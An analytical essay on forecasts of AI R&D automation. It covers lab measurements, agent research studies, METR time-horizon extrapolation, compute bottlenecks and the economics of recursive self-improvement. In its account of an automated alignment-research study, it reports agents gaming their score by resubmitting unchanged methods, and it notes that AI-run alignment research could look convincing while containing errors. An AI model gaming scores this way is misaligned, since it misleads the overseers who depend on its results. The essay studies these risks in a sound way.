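*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks may not reflect how much automation is happening in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to fill this gap by measuring the work directly, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The scale splits the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above, which gives the shares in the table.

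| Level | Who does the work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, autonomous | AI, with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts; a person directs it closely and puts the parts together | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2, from not used to assists | Mostly people | Less than 10% |

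At level 3, an engineer overseeing a training run might tell Claude which measurements to track, read its report and decide whether to stop the run. At level 4, she might ask Claude to keep the run healthy, then approve or correct what it did. Level 5 would go beyond doing that task without her. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes a system that identifies the problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement.

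At level 4, a person still has to understand the work well enough to notice when it has gone wrong. The 26% is also a share of the work, not of the workforce. If Claude led a quarter of every researcher's tasks, Anthropic might still need every researcher. The share could even reach 100% at level 4 without anyone being replaced, because Anthropic's staff would have much more work to supervise.

The increase is still large, since Claude led only 1% of the work in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The exact figures are less certain. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the line between closely directing an AI and supervising it is bound to be unclear. Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026)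 reports that the company acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. A model that rated borderline cases too high could classify a lot of level 3 work as level 4, but this would produce the increase only if the ratings had become more generous since March.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 can be misread in the same way. In August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one day. This measures how long the agents run, and an agent can run all day on a task that a person would finish in a morning. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the number shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, "not how many researchers those agents can replace".

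Epoch AI's scale also allows a rough comparison of the research milestones. OpenAI's intern, which works under human direction, belongs around level 3. Its automated AI researcher, which works under supervision, would need level 4 across most research tasks, and SAR would need level 5 on all of them. OpenAI hasn't described its milestones this way, but if the mapping is roughly right, the best-known date from any lab is for a system that humans still supervise.

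### One person, several forecasts

Suppose a researcher expects AI to take over the programming at AI companies in 2027, to do research under human supervision in 2028, and to do research independently in 2031. She expects machines to be able to do every occupation, and every task, by 2042. Even if she never changes her mind, her forecast will sound early or late depending on which of these milestones an interviewer asks about.

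| Milestone in the question | Her date | Someone else's date | How she sounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All programming at an AI company | 2027 | LEAP experts: 2030 for eight-hour software tasks, a lower bar | Like an insider |
| AI research under human supervision | 2028 | OpenAI: March 2028 | Like an insider |
| A successor model with no human involvement | 2031 | Clark: second half of 2028 | More cautious than an insider |
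| Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | AI Impacts respondents: 2042 | Like a typical surveyed researcher |
| Every occupation | 2042 | AI Impacts respondents: 2098 | More extreme than nearly any academic |

Her forecast for supervised research would place her with the labs, and her HLMI forecast would place her with the academics. A journalist comparing the two could report that the camps are 14 years apart, which is exactly the gap between OpenAI's target and the AI Impacts date, even though both forecasts come from one person whose views are consistent.

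### How much of the gap definitions could explain

The example shows that definitions could explain the whole gap, but only if surveyed researchers separate the milestones as widely as she does.

The LEAP experts might expect OpenAI's milestone before AGI, since they put eight-hour software tasks in 2030 and AGI in 2050. OpenAI's automated AI researcher is presumably at least as hard to build as a system that can do those software tasks, and no harder than AGI that can do every desk job. If the experts agree, their date for it would fall between 2030 and 2050, and differing definitions would account for between zero and about 20 years of the 22-year gap. The institute could narrow that range by asking the panel to forecast the milestone in OpenAI's exact wording.

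The AI Impacts respondents seem to expect a much shorter gap between research automation and full automation than the imaginary researcher does, who leaves 14 years between supervised research and everything else. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. The 50% date was 2042, five years before the date for every task.

If the date for writing a paper moved five years earlier between 2023 and December 2024, as the HLMI date did, it would now be about 2037. That is still nine years after OpenAI's target. The comparison is imperfect, since only about 250 people answered each question of this kind, and a good paper is not the same as a useful improvement to a frontier model. AI Impacts also counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, so the date for a system that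 actually exists might be later.

These respondents' answers are hard to treat as one consistent picture of the future. They gave machines a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but a 50% chance of doing every task within 24. Different people answered the two questions, but the group's forecasts are still inconsistent, because doing every task includes solving those problems.

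Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 is the best test because his milestone is nearly the same as HLMI, which the surveyed researchers had just forecast for 2042. His is somewhat easier to meet, since AI has to surpass only "almost all" humans at "almost all" things, with no condition on cost.

The survey forecasts also depend on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year answered 2040 in the 2023 round, the earliest date from any version of the question. Subtracting another five years for the shift by December 2024 gives 2035, eight years after 2027, the later of Amodei's dates. If we use this earliest survey date, wording could account for about half of the 15-year gap.

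Insiders also put their milestones close together. Clark's date for a successor built with no human involvement is only a few months after OpenAI's target for a supervised AI researcher, though his milestone is much harder. If both groups expect supervised research, independent research and nearly everything else within a few years of one another, but the surveyed researchers expect them all a decade or more later than insiders do, then matching the definitions will move each group's dates by only a few years and leave most of the gap between them.

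## Checking what kind of research each group means

Two people can agree on a milestone but mean different work by "AI research." A lab researcher may think of raising a model's score on a test, while a professor may think of answering a question nobody has asked before. Today's AI is much better at the first kind of work, so the lab researcher may expect automation sooner.

### A week at a lab and a week at a university

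Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab wants the next model to write better code. She changes the mix of training data, trains a small model on the company's cluster and checks whether its score has gone up. If it hasn't, she changes something else. She may run dozens of these experiments in a week, and if a change works, she tries it on a larger model.

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although its supply of chips had also grown a lot. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours.

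A PhD student at a university spends more of her week deciding what to ask. She reads other people's papers, tests her idea on a handful of chips, and writes a paper to persuade reviewers that her result is correct and new. Reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Their verdict comes months after she started and isn't very reliable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two years in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a rerun would have rejected about half of those accepted.

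The two jobs overlap, since university researchers also chase benchmark scores and labs employ people to work on ideas that may lead nowhere.

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives an earlier account of how the work divides into tasks, based on interviews with eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but these tasks seemed to take relatively little time. Coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior people. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D*, rates how easily AI could take over each part of the work.

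| Work | How easy to automate | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code for a first version | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
| Debugging | Easier | People can check a fix, and even simple fixes save time |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | The work is often repetitive |
| Making systems more efficient | Unclear | Interviewees had mixed opinions of AI's reasoning and reliability |
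| Organising training across many chips | Unclear | AI's training data leave out many of the details |
| Planning particular experiments | Unclear | Interviewees disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Choosing research directions | Harder | It takes deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Interpreting results | Harder | It takes deep reasoning in new situations, and mistakes are costly |

Some lab work is in the harder rows. Organising training across thousands of chips is mainly a problem for labs, and they publish little about how they do it. One interviewee also pointed out that frontier research involves training methods that work on large models but not on small ones. Experiments on small models could miss those methods.

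### What AI can do with a score to aim at

Suppose one in a hundred of an agent's ideas works. If the agent tries 150 of them, it has a 78% chance of finding at least one that works, provided a test can identify it. The agent doesn't need good judgement about which idea to try first, but each attempt has to use few resources, the result has to come back quickly, and the score has to measure the right thing.

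Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a simple test of this kind. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

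Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs haven't become 52 times as fast. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code. The human figure covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on problems closer to a lab's daily research. They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A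 separate program scored the result. The agents then read one another's findings and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

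For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the faults but didn't eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The comparison group was 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

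Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people got one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it was. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had only low human scores to beat. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

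Working towards a score also gives agents an incentive to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

The experiment most relevant to frontier labs used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the same ten faults, but the result suggests that this approach isn't limited to tiny models.

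### What happened without a score

People don't agree on what counts as open-ended research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, although their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment themselves, but Kirgis and colleagues class it as automatically verifiable because a program could score the answer.

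For their own test, Kirgis and colleagues wanted questions that no program could score. They took one from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The first was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, chips for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

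They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. In 2024, only the two most optimistic of Owen's eight interviewees expected agents to carry out experiments from a plain description within five years. Agents did so in about two years.

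The agents weren't short of ideas at the start either. Both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and the personality paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest score either paper received on any criterion.

The problems began after the first experiments. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few warning signals. When they failed, it argued that no such signal could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewing tools flagged many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither started over, although both had money left. R&D World puts their spending at about $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000.

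Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. This agent found a real dataset to test its idea on, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. But the GPT agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Two questions are a very small sample. Before the runs, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak accept or better. If that was right and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The low scores are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

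Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days the agents had. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so a good PhD student might also have failed. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left much of their budget unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices. However, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon, and they disclose this.

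Chen and colleagues compared agents with people who had eight hours and no feedback, while Kirgis and colleagues compared agents with people who had months. A fairer test would give people and agents the same six days on both kinds of question.

### Whether a lab can rely on measurable work

Anthropic argues that AI could do most of the work of improving models without ever having an idea as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its account, such ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

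Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle it. But the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments relied on other people's ideas. They built 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy on an approach from a 2023 paper. When they worked without a literature review, they closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29%, though this was a single run. Agents can make progress by applying published ideas, but that progress may slow once they have used up the best ones unless someone keeps producing more.

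Someone also has to choose the score. When the agents in the same study aimed at only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. People had selected and checked the sets of benchmarks that worked. Some safety problems have no good benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that on such problems, research by AI agents could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A lab could then wrongly believe it had made a model safe.

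Even on work with a checkable result, agents often need help. OpenAI found that people intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, counting only tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could determine. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour spent fixing the agent's work, so the figure doesn't show how much time people spent. Still, it contrasts with Kirgis and colleagues' test, in which agents finished the engineering almost unaided. One possible reason is that a lab's systems are much larger and mostly private, so models' training data contains little about them.

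Anthropic has tried to measure the judgement that people still supply. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that 20% holds for Mythos Preview, the model would match researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were wrong turns. Claude could be useful as a second opinion long before it could replace the researcher.

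The sceptics' inference also has a weakness, because a lab doesn't need its agents to write papers that NeurIPS would accept. It wouldn't care that both of the agents' papers broke the page limit, and it might not mind an unoriginal method if the next model improves. Abandoning a good idea after one small test would hurt a lab too, but supervising researchers can catch that mistake. Agents that need such supervision may be enough for OpenAI's target, which allows it, but not for building a model with no human involvement.

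The evidence that the two groups picture different work is also weaker than one might expect. Owen's interviewees disagreed mainly about when AI would be able to do the engineering, and much less about which tasks mattered. He interviewed only eight people, and they discussed only the next five years. But Field and colleagues heard something similar a year later, when 17 of their 25 interviewees described a path in which AI gets better at programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries.

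The difference between the two kinds of research probably matters most when comparing OpenAI's target with the AI Impacts question about writing a high-quality machine-learning paper. Writing such a paper is close to university research, while OpenAI's target is for work at a lab. This could explain part of the nine-year gap between them. It does little to explain the 15-year gap between Amodei and the surveyed researchers, whose milestones included both kinds of research.

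## Separating trend extrapolation from bottleneck reasoning

Two people can mean the same thing by automated AI research and look at the same test results, yet predict dates for it ten years apart, because one extends the trend and the other looks for bottlenecks. Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that lab staff more often trust the trend and academics more often see bottlenecks.

### What researchers said about the path ahead

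Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and asked whether there was a clear, continuous path to automating AI research.

Most of the lab researchers thought incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research. The academics were more divided, and several named major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Former lab staff had mixed views. Most participants from other companies and nonprofits also expected major obstacles, so the split seems to be between people inside and outside the frontier labs rather than between industry and universities.

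The interviewees gave several explanations for the difference in expectations. A former lab researcher thought it came mainly from first-hand experience. People in the labs remember how weak the models were two and four years earlier, and they remember the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". A current lab researcher thought it mattered what people feel free to discuss. Lab leaders encourage talk about AI improving itself, while academics may worry that such talk will lose them funding. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise an idea looks as if they don't understand it. Others mentioned that believers leave academia for the labs, and that labs want to impress investors.

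Of these explanations, only first-hand experience gives outsiders a reason to move their forecasts towards the labs' dates. Even that reason has a weakness, because people who remember every failed objection may remember failed promises less well.

Most of the interviewees had probably thought about the question before. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. Lab researchers who find the question silly may have ignored the invitation.

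Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to classify each transcript for their charts, which could also have exaggerated the split between lab researchers and academics. The example prompt they published, which is for a different question, told Claude what type of organisation the person worked for. If the prompt about the path ahead did the same, it may have biased Claude towards classifying borderline answers as the view typical of the person's group. The sample included only seven lab researchers, so two such mistakes would noticeably change the results.

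Interviewees also used both kinds of reasoning. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five, and one of the people worried about data worked at a frontier lab. The PhD student who doubted that language models could produce paradigm-changing ideas still expected AI to find ways of making pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) significantly more efficient within a year or two. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Most disagreement was about how serious the obstacles are and how long they will last.

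### Turning a trend into a date

One lab researcher made a forecast during the interview by assuming that the time horizon at 50% success doubles every four months and guessing that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away. "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar," the researcher said. Five doublings would take 20 months, so counting from the summer of 2025, AI would reach a 40-hour horizon in the spring of 2027.

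The same method works from a later starting point. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

At 80% success, the model's horizon was only 3.1 hours, and it would have to double 5.8 times to reach one working month. The table shows when each horizon would reach that length.

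| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months: spring 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 23 months: February 2028 | 40 months: July 2029 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. At the time, extending the long-run trend implied that AI would complete month-long tasks in 2030. The faster recent pace has brought that date forward by two or three years.

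An error in the starting time horizon would change the forecasts less than an error in the doubling time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks may have inflated the best models' 50% horizons, and that a correction might lower them by about 30%. Starting from 11 hours instead of 16 would add two months to the fastest forecast in the table, whereas lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven would add ten.

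A bigger problem is where the extrapolation starts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the extrapolation runs from there to a month, entirely beyond what METR can currently measure. The error bars were already wide at shorter horizons. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

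The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models were in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a lab could train for them, even by accident. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets. I think the reply defends the past trend well but gives little evidence about untested tasks.

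Past data also can't show whether growth will stay exponential. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the results up to March 2025 much better than the alternatives METR tried, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. Growth could also speed up, since an AI that could do every task a person can would have an unlimited horizon. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets, and according to METR, changing it can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. People who extrapolate the same trend can therefore disagree by 22 years, which is also the gap between OpenAI's target and the LEAP experts' median.

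The trend also depends on what labs spend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010. Two more years at that rate would require 16 to 25 times as much compute. Labs may manage it, but power, money or politics could hinder them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

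Even if the extrapolation is right, an AI with a one-month horizon isn't necessarily an automated AI researcher. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people whose times set the human baseline had little background on them. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Most month-long work also involves other people, and METR had no tasks in which an AI works with a human over several rounds, so it calls speculation about months-long horizons "fraught". The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for handing over important work.

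Code that passes a test can still have other problems. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard coding test.

Anthropic extends its own trend further, to a system that designs and develops its successor autonomously, but says that this is "not inevitable".

### What one slow step does to the whole

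Bottleneck reasoning has its own arithmetic. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) for the untouched part and *p*/*s* for the rest, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the other 20% would take as long as before, so the overall speed-up could not exceed 5 times.

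| Share AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Total speed-up if it goes 100 times as fast | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A much better AI may therefore make little difference if it improves only at things AI could already do. If AI handles 80% of the work, making it 100 times as fast instead of 10 raises the overall speedup from 3.6 times to 4.8. Extending AI to 95% of the work, still at 10 times the speed, raises it to 6.9.

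The formula also helps check claims. If AI makes a lab's research four times as fast, it must be speeding up at least three-quarters of the work, however fast the AI is.

The formula doesn't show whether *p* will stay where it is. Someone who expects the last 20% of tasks to remain human work for decades will expect a modest speed-up. Today's limit matters much less to someone who expects AI to take over half of the remaining tasks every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If doubling the technology level halved that share from 20% to 10%, the limit would rise from 5 to 10. Running more copies of a system that can't do the last 20% would leave the limit at 5.

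Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate how much a longer time horizon raises *p*. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI with a longer horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a real lab can change it. If thinking takes much less time but experiments still need a lot of compute, researchers can think harder before running each one. One of the main disagreements about compute is how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

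### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

If a lab suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, the researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run small ones first and learn more from each result. Research labour would then be a substitute for compute. Or they might all have good ideas that can't be tested without large training runs, and spend most of their time waiting. In that case, labour and compute would be complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

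Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the *elasticity of substitution*. This is the percentage by which a lab increases its compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more AI labour can keep adding to progress. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the gains from extra labour run out.

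Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on this inconclusive. They rely on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimated the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on people and chips between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models about whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. The first model counts total research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so the two look like strong substitutes. The estimate is high because compute became much cheaper relative to pay over the decade, and the labs bought much more of it per person.

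The second model counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all. As the largest models grew, the cost of each experiment near their size rose faster than researchers' pay, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on experiments.

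Which of the two models is closer to the truth depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at large scale. If they predict it well, a lab can test ideas with little compute, which favors the first model. If AI systems became better than people at making such predictions, they could ease the compute shortage even in the second model. The compute bottleneck therefore depends partly on research judgement, on which agents did badly in the open-ended tests.

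The data can't settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research compute in most of those years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio wouldn't change the elasticity if it was off by the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

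Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A lab could also randomly assign teams different amounts of each, but that would be expensive.

A shortage of chips also affects some forecasts more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *R&D automatability*, when AI can make improvements at least as good as people's at the same cost, from *self-sustaining acceleration*, when AI speeds up progress without any growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. A chip shortage could prevent the acceleration without delaying automatability. But any forecast that relies on AI speeding up its own development before R&D is automated would have to be later.

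### Has AI started to speed up its own progress?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the labs are to self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three things:

return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use Epoch AI's capability index, on which making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain would also have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

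They then check this against what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed about the later Mythos Preview reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold of 15%. At 15% per point, staff would have become roughly ten times as productive.

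Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures people's productivity rather than research output, which depends on compute too. Both problems would put the real figure further below the threshold.

But the 9% is an average, and they think the effect of each extra point is growing. If staff productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent increase would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The start and end values alone can't show whether this has happened.

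Growth in OpenAI's internal use of coding models also suggests that AI has recently become much more useful in research. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run these models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI found more uses for the models, but growth from such a small base doesn't show how much research they do.

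The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. If a lab's kernels, the pieces of code that run calculations on a chip, already reach 50% of the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect AI engineer could only double their speed. An AI that improves some algorithms but not others will eventually be held back by the ones it can't improve, just as the untouched 20% limits a research project. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI may get better at measurable research tasks without getting much better at the broader work people pay for. In that case, their model would show AI research speeding up even though experts who forecast a long wait for AGI were right.

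Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, review the possible bottlenecks and don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. This is a much weaker claim than predicting one, but it should still worry anyone who is counting on a particular bottleneck to prevent it.

### A paper signed by academics and lab leaders

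In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues use both kinds of reasoning to support their forecast that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. The paper's 22 authors include academics and lab leaders.

Part of their case is an extrapolation from METR's results, which they use to suggest that AI systems may complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They say that horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, but slower growth would be enough to meet their date. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach three working months by June 2028 if it doubled every 5.4 months, and about four years of work if it doubled every three months. Their date is therefore fairly cautious as an extrapolation, although it has the same weaknesses as any other extrapolation from METR's tasks.

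Chan and colleagues then ask whether each bottleneck would stop the loop. To assess diminishing returns, they use estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, from three areas of AI research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. With average values for the three areas, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

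That calculation leaves out compute and data shortages, and the estimates of *r* are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, where progress would slow down instead. The past data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some gains that look like better research may have depended on having more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make them too low. Cunningham and colleagues put a similar quantity at 1, the borderline between progress speeding up and slowing down.

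Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu and call the evidence on compute mixed. They have no direct evidence on long training runs and little on which tasks will be hardest to automate. They also accept that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

The paper shows that academics and lab leaders can agree on a list of bottlenecks, on what is unknown about them, and on a short timeline for automating most AI research. It doesn't show that academics in general agree with the labs, since people who thought the argument was wrong are unlikely to have signed it. It also gives no estimate of when *all* AI research will be automated, although the bottlenecks matter most for full automation.

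### Replies from each side

People who trust the trend can point to bottlenecks that have already eased. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that models had only recently become able to rank their own answers. Researchers also worried that labs would run out of internet text for training, but in maths and coding, labs have partly got round this by having models learn from their own successful attempts. Most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators expected agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents finished the engineering work.

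This is a good reason to doubt anyone who names an obstacle and assumes it will last for decades, but a weaker reason to expect every obstacle to be overcome on schedule. The examples are mostly tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is the part of research where sceptics already expected AI to do well. Humans may still do the remaining work because it is harder to automate.

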